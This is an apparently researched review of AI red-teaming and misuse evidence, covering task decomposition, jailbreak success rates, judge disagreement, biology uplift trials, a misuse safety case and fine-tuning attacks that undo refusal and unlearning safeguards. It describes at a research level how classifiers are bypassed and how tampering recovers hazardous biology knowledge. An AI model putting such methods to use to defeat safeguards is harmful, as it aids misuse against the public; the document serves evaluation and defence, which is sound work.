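Decomposition, which splits a harmful task into pieces, is also harder to detect than jailbreaking. The researchers gave single prompts to Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and measured how often it rated a harmful prompt as more dangerous than a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Llama Guard scored 71% on jailbreak prompts and 60% on the pieces of split tasks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 89% and 76%.

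Brown and colleagues therefore propose a stateful defence, which judges a user's history instead of a single prompt. It keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model look for a pattern. With a larger Llama model as the judge, the score for split tasks rose from 71% to 86%. An attacker can still weaken it by mixing in many innocent questions, which causes more false alarms. The defence also depends on linking requests to the same person. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen from one victim's software supplier.

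### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

Misusers choose their own goals, while red-teamers usually work from instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions are as open as "make the AI behave badly", and others name a specific risk and list its subcategories. Human red-teamers get between thirty minutes and two weeks, and their instructions often include rules about what not to do, which the espionage and influence groups above did not have.

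To measure the effect of wording, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions and refined them with PAIR. The researchers sent all the attacks to five open-weight models, and another language model judged the 20,812 usable results.

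| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, medium or narrow description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered almost as much as the model under attack. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. A developer comparing two models' scores could therefore mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in safety. The main patterns reappeared with a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target.

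The effects of examples and definitions are less certain, because the five original texts differed in other ways besides whether they included them. A higher success rate also doesn't always mean a better test, because an attacker with a broad instruction can choose easier harms, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with the broad instruction and about 5% with the two narrower ones, probably because the narrower requests were more likely to trigger refusals. All the attackers in this experiment were AI models, so human red-teamers may respond to instructions differently.

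### Why detected misuse is a biased sample

The companies' reports can't be treated as a fair picture of misuse, because they leave out whatever the companies fail to detect. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic identifies suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Requests that look ordinary are harder to detect in these ways. Suppose 100 misusers rely on well-known jailbreaks and 900 make requests that look ordinary. If the company catches half of the first group and 2% of the second, it will find 50 jailbreakers and 18 others. Jailbreakers would then make up 74% of detected misusers but only 10% of all misusers.

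Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because the company knew enough about them to classify their techniques, which probably favours long and active operations. This selection could bias the published cases in the opposite direction from detection, towards unusual methods and away from common jailbreaks, so the net bias is unknown.

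Trends can also mislead. Guru and colleagues rated 33.5% of accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56.1% in the second. They believe misusers are attempting riskier operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. It also links two influence campaigns, one that Anthropic had exposed and one that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. Sometimes the AI-written material is only part of a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to a fake institute. If someone runs an open-weight model on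 their own computer, the developer may see none of the activity.

The best test of whether red-teaming predicts misuse would compare attack success rates before release with counts of misuse afterwards, across many models. None of the studies above does this. Williams and colleagues paired OpenAI's tests with later behaviour, but counted all replies that broke the rules, whoever had asked for them. Counts of deliberate misuse are scarce. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects.

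FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic says that none of its published cases involved Fable or its Mythos models, except one in which someone illicitly used a model's outputs to train another. These findings are consistent, but they are weak evidence that the test predicted real-world misuse. The newest models may have been available for only part of the period the cases cover, December 2025 to August 2026. Misusers may also have preferred older models that already did what they needed.

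## Does a successful jailbreak in testing mean a harmful outcome in the world?

A successful jailbreak in testing shows that one safeguard failed. Harm follows only if the answer is correct, if it adds to what the person could have found elsewhere, and if they are able and willing to act on it. An attack success rate doesn't measure any of these conditions, so it can greatly overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because a real attacker can ask follow-up questions, check one model's answer against another's, and copy someone else's jailbreak.

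The best evidence on these conditions comes from biology. The strongest models keep most of their ability when jailbroken, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, access to leading models did not significantly increase the number of beginners who finished the work.

### What judges count as success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest relied on earlier work or left the decision to the model acting as judge.

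To see how much this matters, the researchers gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which two small Llama models had produced under one attack. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and counted 48 successes, or 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's. The success rates from the automated judges ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the human had counted as successes.

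The choice of judge even changed which model looked weaker. HarmBench's classifier put the first attack's success rate at 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. HarmBench's classifier had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews from Llama 3. OpenAI's tool had flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human did not count as successes, and 32 of those appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Large differences depended less on the judge. A second attack, which tampers with the model's internal activations, had a far higher success rate than the first under all eight judges.

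Wan and colleagues say the disagreement arises partly because judges tend to confuse whether the model did what the request asked with whether the result could cause harm. Their own labelling rule combines the two. An answer about weapons or hacking counts if it offers steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work, while a fake news story must be believable enough to do damage. So for the most dangerous requests, even the human labels don't show that the instructions would work.

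### Do jailbroken models still give good answers?

Researchers can't safely check whether bomb instructions work. For *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. All eight jailbreaks got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. On that evidence, many of the answers counted in a high attack success rate could be useless.

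Newer models have weakened that reassurance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. The questions came from five multiple-choice science tests, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. They defined the loss as

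loss = 1 − (accuracy when jailbroken / accuracy without a jailbreak).

The table averages their published results over the five tests. The last column averages the five separate losses, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the first two columns.

| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
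| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

An attacker cares more about how accurate a jailbroken model still is than about how much accuracy the jailbreak took away. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning still outscores Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6 lost an average of 7.7% of its accuracy across five tests. Nearly two-thirds of that loss came from a test on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%.

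The averages also include many jailbreaks that would fail against Anthropic's current safeguards. The strongest jailbreak, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced the same model's accuracy by only 2%. In a separate check with 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's classifier 92% to 100% of the time on the three models the classifier protects, so an attacker using it can get around the classifier with little loss of quality.

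Small losses in accuracy can still add up in long tasks. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row and nobody catches a mistake. If accuracy per answer falls from 83.6% to 76.5%, the project's chance of success falls from 17% to 7%. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training longer biology tasks that required research and tools. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average. The researchers had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to such tasks, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

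They advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model less capable. The data support this for short questions to strong models, but they come from one company's models and from harmless questions used in place of harmful ones.

### Why uplift studies need a comparison group

Even a correct answer may add little if the person could have found it with a search engine. Uplift is how much more people achieve with the model than without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group without the model. If 30% of participants finish a task with a chatbot's help, the uplift could be large or zero, depending on how many would have finished anyway.

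Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming exercises usually end when harmful content appears and rarely include such a baseline. They want uplift studies to have at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

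A ratio of 1 means no uplift. Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they don't show the size of the change. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, though the second adds 100 times as many successes. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study, the absence of successes may be due to chance. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, a comparison group of 30 would have a 55% chance of including none of them.

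*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to several leading models from 2025 with novices who had only the internet, and also tested the models alone. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The model-only results matter because they show that a study of typical beginners can understate what someone who is good at using the models would achieve.

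Accuracy on computer-based tasks doesn't show that anyone can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory performance with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models with the providers' safety classifiers switched off. The other half could use only the internet.

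Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That gives U = 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial of this size would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase but probably have missed a doubling. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the uplift for a typical task at about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

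In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a lack of hands-on skill is only part of the explanation. They reread the participants' chats and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished, which made lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

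The trial may therefore understate what people could do with current models. In further cautions published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors notes that four new leading models came out during the trial and that 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photo of their work to get help. The trial also covered only beginners, so it doesn't show what models add for experts. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, reassuring results from a trial of a difficult workflow may not apply to that route.

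Making people more capable does not translate directly into more attacks, either. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. They therefore expected a smaller effect in the world than in the laboratory, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

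### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to connect all these links in one calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They measure how long the safeguards delay an attacker instead of how often an attack works:

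1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get the information from the protected model. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model, so a jailbreak that ruins the answer earns little.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(r), for the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.
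5. An uplift model converts the curve into expected damage per year, which the developer compares with a limit set in advance.

The table lists the uplift model's inputs, with invented values for a small illustration.

| Input | Meaning | Source | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Experts | 10 |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | Experts | $1 billion |
| T | Time a novice invests | Experts | 60 days in 8 attempts, 120 days in 2 |
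| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Experts | 0.1% at 60 days, 0.5% at 120 |
| p_pre(t) | The same with an unprotected assistant | Experts and capability tests | 0.5% at 30 days, 2% at 60, 6% at 120 |
| Q | Requests per day | Experts and capability tests | 2 |
| E(r) | Time spent getting past safeguards | Red team | Half a day per request |

The model assumes that a novice makes the same requests with or without safeguards and simply takes longer:

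p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

With an unprotected assistant, a novice makes 60 requests in 30 days. Getting past the safeguards 60 times adds 30 days, so the same progress takes 60 days. With the protected assistant, the chance of success is therefore 0.5% after 60 days and 2% after 120 days.

The expected number of successes per year is 8 × 0.1% + 2 × 0.5% = 0.018 with no assistant, and 8 × 0.5% + 2 × 2% = 0.08 with the protected one. The difference is 0.062, or $62 million in expected damage per year. Without safeguards it would be $262 million. (The published formula for risk with no assistant contains p_pre where it should have p_none. Used as printed, it would give minus $200 million here.)

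In this example, safeguards cut the uplift by a factor of about four. The result is proportional to a and D, so a tenfold error in an expert's guess at either one would change it more than the safeguards do. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and suggest choosing cautious values.

The model also gives wrong results when the safeguards are very strong. As E(r) grows, p_post can fall below p_none, which would mean the assistant makes novices less dangerous than they would be without it. This happens because novices in the equation never stop struggling with the safeguards, whereas a real novice would give up and return to the internet. The developer should therefore use p_none as a lower bound on p_post.

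### Can red-teamers stand in for real attackers?

The calculation assumes that red-teamers are, on average, more competent than novice attackers and have comparable resources and good incentives. Clymer and colleagues would hire them for their skill at evading safeguards, pay them for success, and make sure they own no shares in the developer. The red-teamers can also start with the easiest requests, and they see a score after each submission, while a real novice may not know that an answer is wrong until an experiment fails. These choices probably lead the calculation to overestimate the risk from a novice working alone.

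But novices don't have to work alone, and the best of a large crowd may do much better than the average. Suppose each of ten red-teamers has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and each of 5,000 outsiders has a 0.1% chance. The red team then has about a 10% chance of finding one, and the outsiders have a chance of over 99%. Once someone posts it, E(r) drops towards zero for everyone, and the uplift in the illustration rises from $62 million to $262 million. Clymer and colleagues anticipate this, and would keep the red team working after release, let it buy jailbreaks on black markets, and require the developer to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In their example simulation, risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because each attempt is slow. They acknowledge that the argument would not hold for harms that take only a few days.

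Some attackers may also face lower barriers than the red team measures. People often make requests that look ordinary, as the documented misuse cases showed, so safeguards have little to block. In the on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. E(r) was apparently close to zero for them, although they were answering test questions with 2025 models and some had experience testing or prompting models.

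Not all attackers are novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. A scientist starts with a higher chance of success, may need fewer answers, and can spot a wrong one. The safety case defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer would need different values for p_none, p_pre and Q, and probably a different red team, before applying it to scientists.

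## Do prompt attacks reveal what deliberate fine-tuning can bring out?

Prompt attacks are a poor guide to what someone can get out of a model by fine-tuning it. When Che and colleagues attacked the same models in both ways, a safeguard that looked stronger against prompts was weaker against changes to the weights. Fine-tuning is a better guide to what prompts can bring out, because it usually recovers at least as much as the best prompt does. But a fine-tuning test covers only the amount of training that the tester tried, and an attacker who has the weights can train the model further.

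### Testing whether models had really forgotten

Che and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They applied eight unlearning methods and saved eight snapshots of the model during each method's training. They also included one model published by another team, for a total of 65 models.

WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological weapons, was used to measure what each model still knew. Its questions don't ask for directly hazardous information. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, and the original model scored 0.70. The knowledge an attack recovers is the model's accuracy after the attack minus its accuracy before. Each question has a known answer, so this measure avoids the unreliable judges used to calculate many attack success rates.

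A model can also score 0.25 because the unlearning has ruined it. Che and colleagues therefore calculated

unlearning score = [(drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy) − (drop in general ability)] / (0.70 − 0.25).

General ability is a weighted average of two exam-style tests and a conversation test. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on the biology questions but has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting, the best method, cut biology accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01, which gives a score of 0.96.

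Each of the five prompt attacks adds one fixed text to every question, because a text tailored to one question could simply push the model towards the letter of the right answer. Two of the attacks choose the text by calculating how each token affects the model's answer. A third builds it from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and a fourth has another language model write and revise it. The fifth uses a text that the researchers wrote by hand.

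Two of the six tampering attacks alter the model's internal activations, and one deletes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least. The other three are LoRA fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text, LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best snapshot from each unlearning method.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
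|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
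| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting trains the model to turn its internal representation of a forbidden topic into something unrelated. RMU disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text. Both methods lower accuracy to 0.26, close to guessing. The best prompt attack raises accuracy to only 0.28 for the rerouted model and 0.34 for the RMU model, so a developer who ran only prompt attacks would prefer rerouting. But tampering raises it to 0.66 for the rerouted model and 0.57 for the RMU model, which makes rerouting the weaker safeguard for an open-weight release.

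The pattern extends beyond this pair. Across all eight methods, the correlation between their ranking by accuracy under prompts and their ranking by accuracy under tampering is about −0.16. Eight methods are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but these results give a developer no reason to choose an unlearning method by its resistance to prompts.

Two results suggest that fine-tuning on biology papers mostly recovered knowledge still in the models' weights rather than teaching them new biology. The best tampering attack added only 0.01 to the original model's accuracy, so the attacks apparently added little new knowledge. And a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

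Che and colleagues say that unlearning can be undone in 16 steps of fine-tuning, but their list of settings includes longer runs of 50 steps on 400 examples. Their single-step result is therefore better evidence that recovery takes little compute. By comparison, their most compute-intensive prompt attack ran the model up to 25,600 times.

### Correlation and bounds

A tampering test could help predict prompt attacks in two ways. Its results could correlate with those of prompt attacks, so that models that are weak against tampering also tend to be weak against prompts. Or it could set an upper bound, if tampering recovers at least as much as prompts do on the same model. Either can hold without the other. For example, if fine-tuning recovered 40 points from every model and prompts recovered anywhere from 1 to 14, the fine-tuning results would bound the prompt results but not correlate with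 them.

Che and colleagues tabulated the results of the 11 attacks on the 65 models, then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation. Three patterns accounted for 89% of it, so the attacks overlap a great deal. Much of this overlap is among the prompt attacks, whose results had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so a developer who has run four of them learns little from the fifth.

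Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with prompt attacks and with one another. Milder tampering, such as pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, correlated fairly well with prompt attacks. The results of fine-tuning on biology papers differed from those of every other attack, and the strongest of the three patterns roughly separates it from the rest. Prompt attacks are therefore least informative about deliberate fine-tuning.

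Fine-tuning works better as an upper bound on what prompt attacks can achieve. The more successful of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, researchers affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

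If P is the accuracy that the best prompt attack recovers and T is the accuracy that fine-tuning recovers, these results suggest that usually

P ≤ T.

If fine-tuning recovers only 5 points, prompts will probably recover no more than 5, so a developer can use a reassuring tampering test as evidence about prompts. A prompt test gives only a probable minimum for what tampering would recover, so a reassuring result is not evidence that the model resists tampering. Prompts recovered 2 points from the rerouted model, while tampering recovered 40.

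The bound is also loose. For the six methods that left the model reasonably fluent, tampering recovered 31 to 47 points and prompts recovered 1 to 14. Knowing only that prompts will recover less than 31 points doesn't help much in deciding whether a model is safe behind a chat interface. Che and colleagues got more precise forecasts by combining attacks. When they predicted the result of the worst prompt attack from four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. It didn't consistently help predict the result of the average prompt attack.

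### How far the comparison generalises

All 65 models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs. Snapshots from the same run resemble one another, so they aren't independent evidence. If results within a run had a correlation of 0.5, the 64 snapshots would provide about as much information as 14 independent models. Che and colleagues therefore don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

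The results also generalized poorly to a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. After the researchers controlled for each model's WMDP-Bio score, the results of most tampering attacks were only weakly related to performance on the institute's questions. Tampering may help predict how well other attacks will do on the same task, but not how well a model will do on a different one.

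Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals instead of unlearning, using nine existing versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine, all but a model that its makers had already trained to comply with everything. The results of tampering showed no clear correlation with those of the prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The researchers also tried Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Its results correlated with those of tampering, but fine-tuning generally did no better than Cascade, so the bound did not hold for it. The Cascade result matters because a determined attacker is more likely to hold a conversation than to paste one fixed text before every question.

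### Four developers' models before and after fine-tuning

*Illusory Safety*, a FAR.AI study by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), makes a more direct comparison on larger models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The first three were then the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests whose answers are scored by a language model. Refusals score zero, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are.

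Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, all four scored over 80% and rarely refused, even though the four companies had used different safety measures and two of them screened customers' training data. The small differences between the models' original scores would not have helped predict the result.

Plain requests are an easy test, so Murphy and colleagues also tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the original models. Most made the answers more harmful, but few had nearly as much effect as fine-tuning. R1 seemed somewhat less robust to jailbreaks than the other models, but fine-tuning largely erased that difference.

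One fine-tuned version of R1 scored over 93% for harmfulness, but it had stopped reasoning before it answered and its answers were much worse. The researchers left that version out of their main results and read samples from the one they kept. In their follow-up, *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested general knowledge and found that three of four OpenAI models did about as well after the attack as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Neither study measured harmful ability, and general knowledge is only a rough stand-in for it.

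*Jailbreak-Tuning* also contains the best evidence that prompt tests can reveal something about fine-tuning. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts tended to make stronger attacks when the researchers built them into the fine-tuning. A developer could therefore use cheap prompt tests to decide which fine-tuning attacks to try first. Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points, particularly for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts. The finding is also only about the relative strength of attacks, so it doesn't help predict which models will resist them.

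*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, supports the same answer to that second question. It ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under its most harmful attack. Before tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the chat version 0.64, but afterward both scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The base version probably started lower because it had trouble following instructions, not because it had better safeguards. In early tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters had worst-case scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so their larger size did not protect them.

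Without the limit on how much ability a model could lose, the search for the highest harmfulness score lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%, a drop that would leave the model of little use to a criminal.

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can also filter the fine-tuned models' answers. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say that a simple filter would have stopped the attacks they used on closed models, though not more sophisticated ones. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch such a filter off, so any protection has to be in the weights.

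### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have tried to build that protection by training against simulated attacks. An influential early version is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It works as follows:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for a number of steps.
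3. The developer measures how far the attack succeeded on the copy.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would succeed less, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.
5. The process repeats with other simulated attacks.

If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, training looks for the θ that minimises

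λ₁ · (average success of the attack, measured on attack(θ)) + λ₂ · (loss of ordinary ability, measured on θ).

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much ability the developer will give up for resistance.

How well a safeguard resists fine-tuning depends heavily on which attacks the developer simulates in training and how the developer scores them. Tamirisa and colleagues found that with one scoring method, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. Another method produced resistance throughout the simulated attack. The researchers assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps, and tested their models against up to 26 attacks. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps.

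Other teams' tests have been less favourable. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only method that kept accuracy below 0.5 under tampering, but it cut the model's score on the conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12. Hossain and colleagues tested a version that TAR's developers had released. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but it scored only 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format.

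In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred training steps. Some of this gap may come from the units, because one step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 500 steps would cover 8,000 examples. But the review also describes defences that failed when outsiders changed the details of the attack, which a difference in units can't explain.

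### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Hossain and colleagues show how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attack used to test it. They first tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. After that attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score was 0.56 without the defence and 0.07 with it. After a full-strength attack, the score was 0.82 or higher for every version of the defences in this experiment.

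The two attacks differed in both length and data. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) isolated length in *A Few Steps Further* by keeping the data and training objective fixed as the attack continued. They applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights, giving 72 runs on defended models. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

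Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise in every run is not very surprising, since most of the models started near zero and the smallest rise was only 0.022. The comparison with unprotected models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference by the end of training. The six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model finished at 0.528.

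Results on the other models varied more. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. General ability is the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness during the attack | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
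| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

In the Vaccine run, the attacker's model was both more harmful and more capable than the one the developer would have released. In the first VAA run, harmfulness rose but general ability fell to about the level of guessing on a four-option test, so the attacker gained little. Some defences aim for this result, trying to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness instead of preventing the model from learning.

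VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the erosion, but the defence lowered the model's general ability. The defended model scored 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that three passes through the data is a limited attack, so they can't say whether this defence would survive a longer one.

The researchers conclude that most current defences delay malicious fine-tuning, but this may overstate what some of them achieve. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the unprotected model. The study used one harmful dataset and one random seed per run, and it did not test TAR. However, the researchers' survey of 15 defences groups TAR with Booster and CTRAP, which they did test, because all three train against a short simulated attack. In their account,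 such a defence protects the model near its released weights, and enough further training moves the model out of the protected region.

A fine-tuning test that stops at 500 steps therefore gives only a lower bound on the harm that 5,000 steps could achieve, just as testing some prompts gives only a lower bound on what all prompts could achieve. Allowing more steps can't reduce the most harm an attacker can get from a still-useful model, because the attacker can save copies during training and keep the most harmful one that is still useful. Someone attacking the VAA version of Qwen3, for example, could have stopped near the peak of 0.363.

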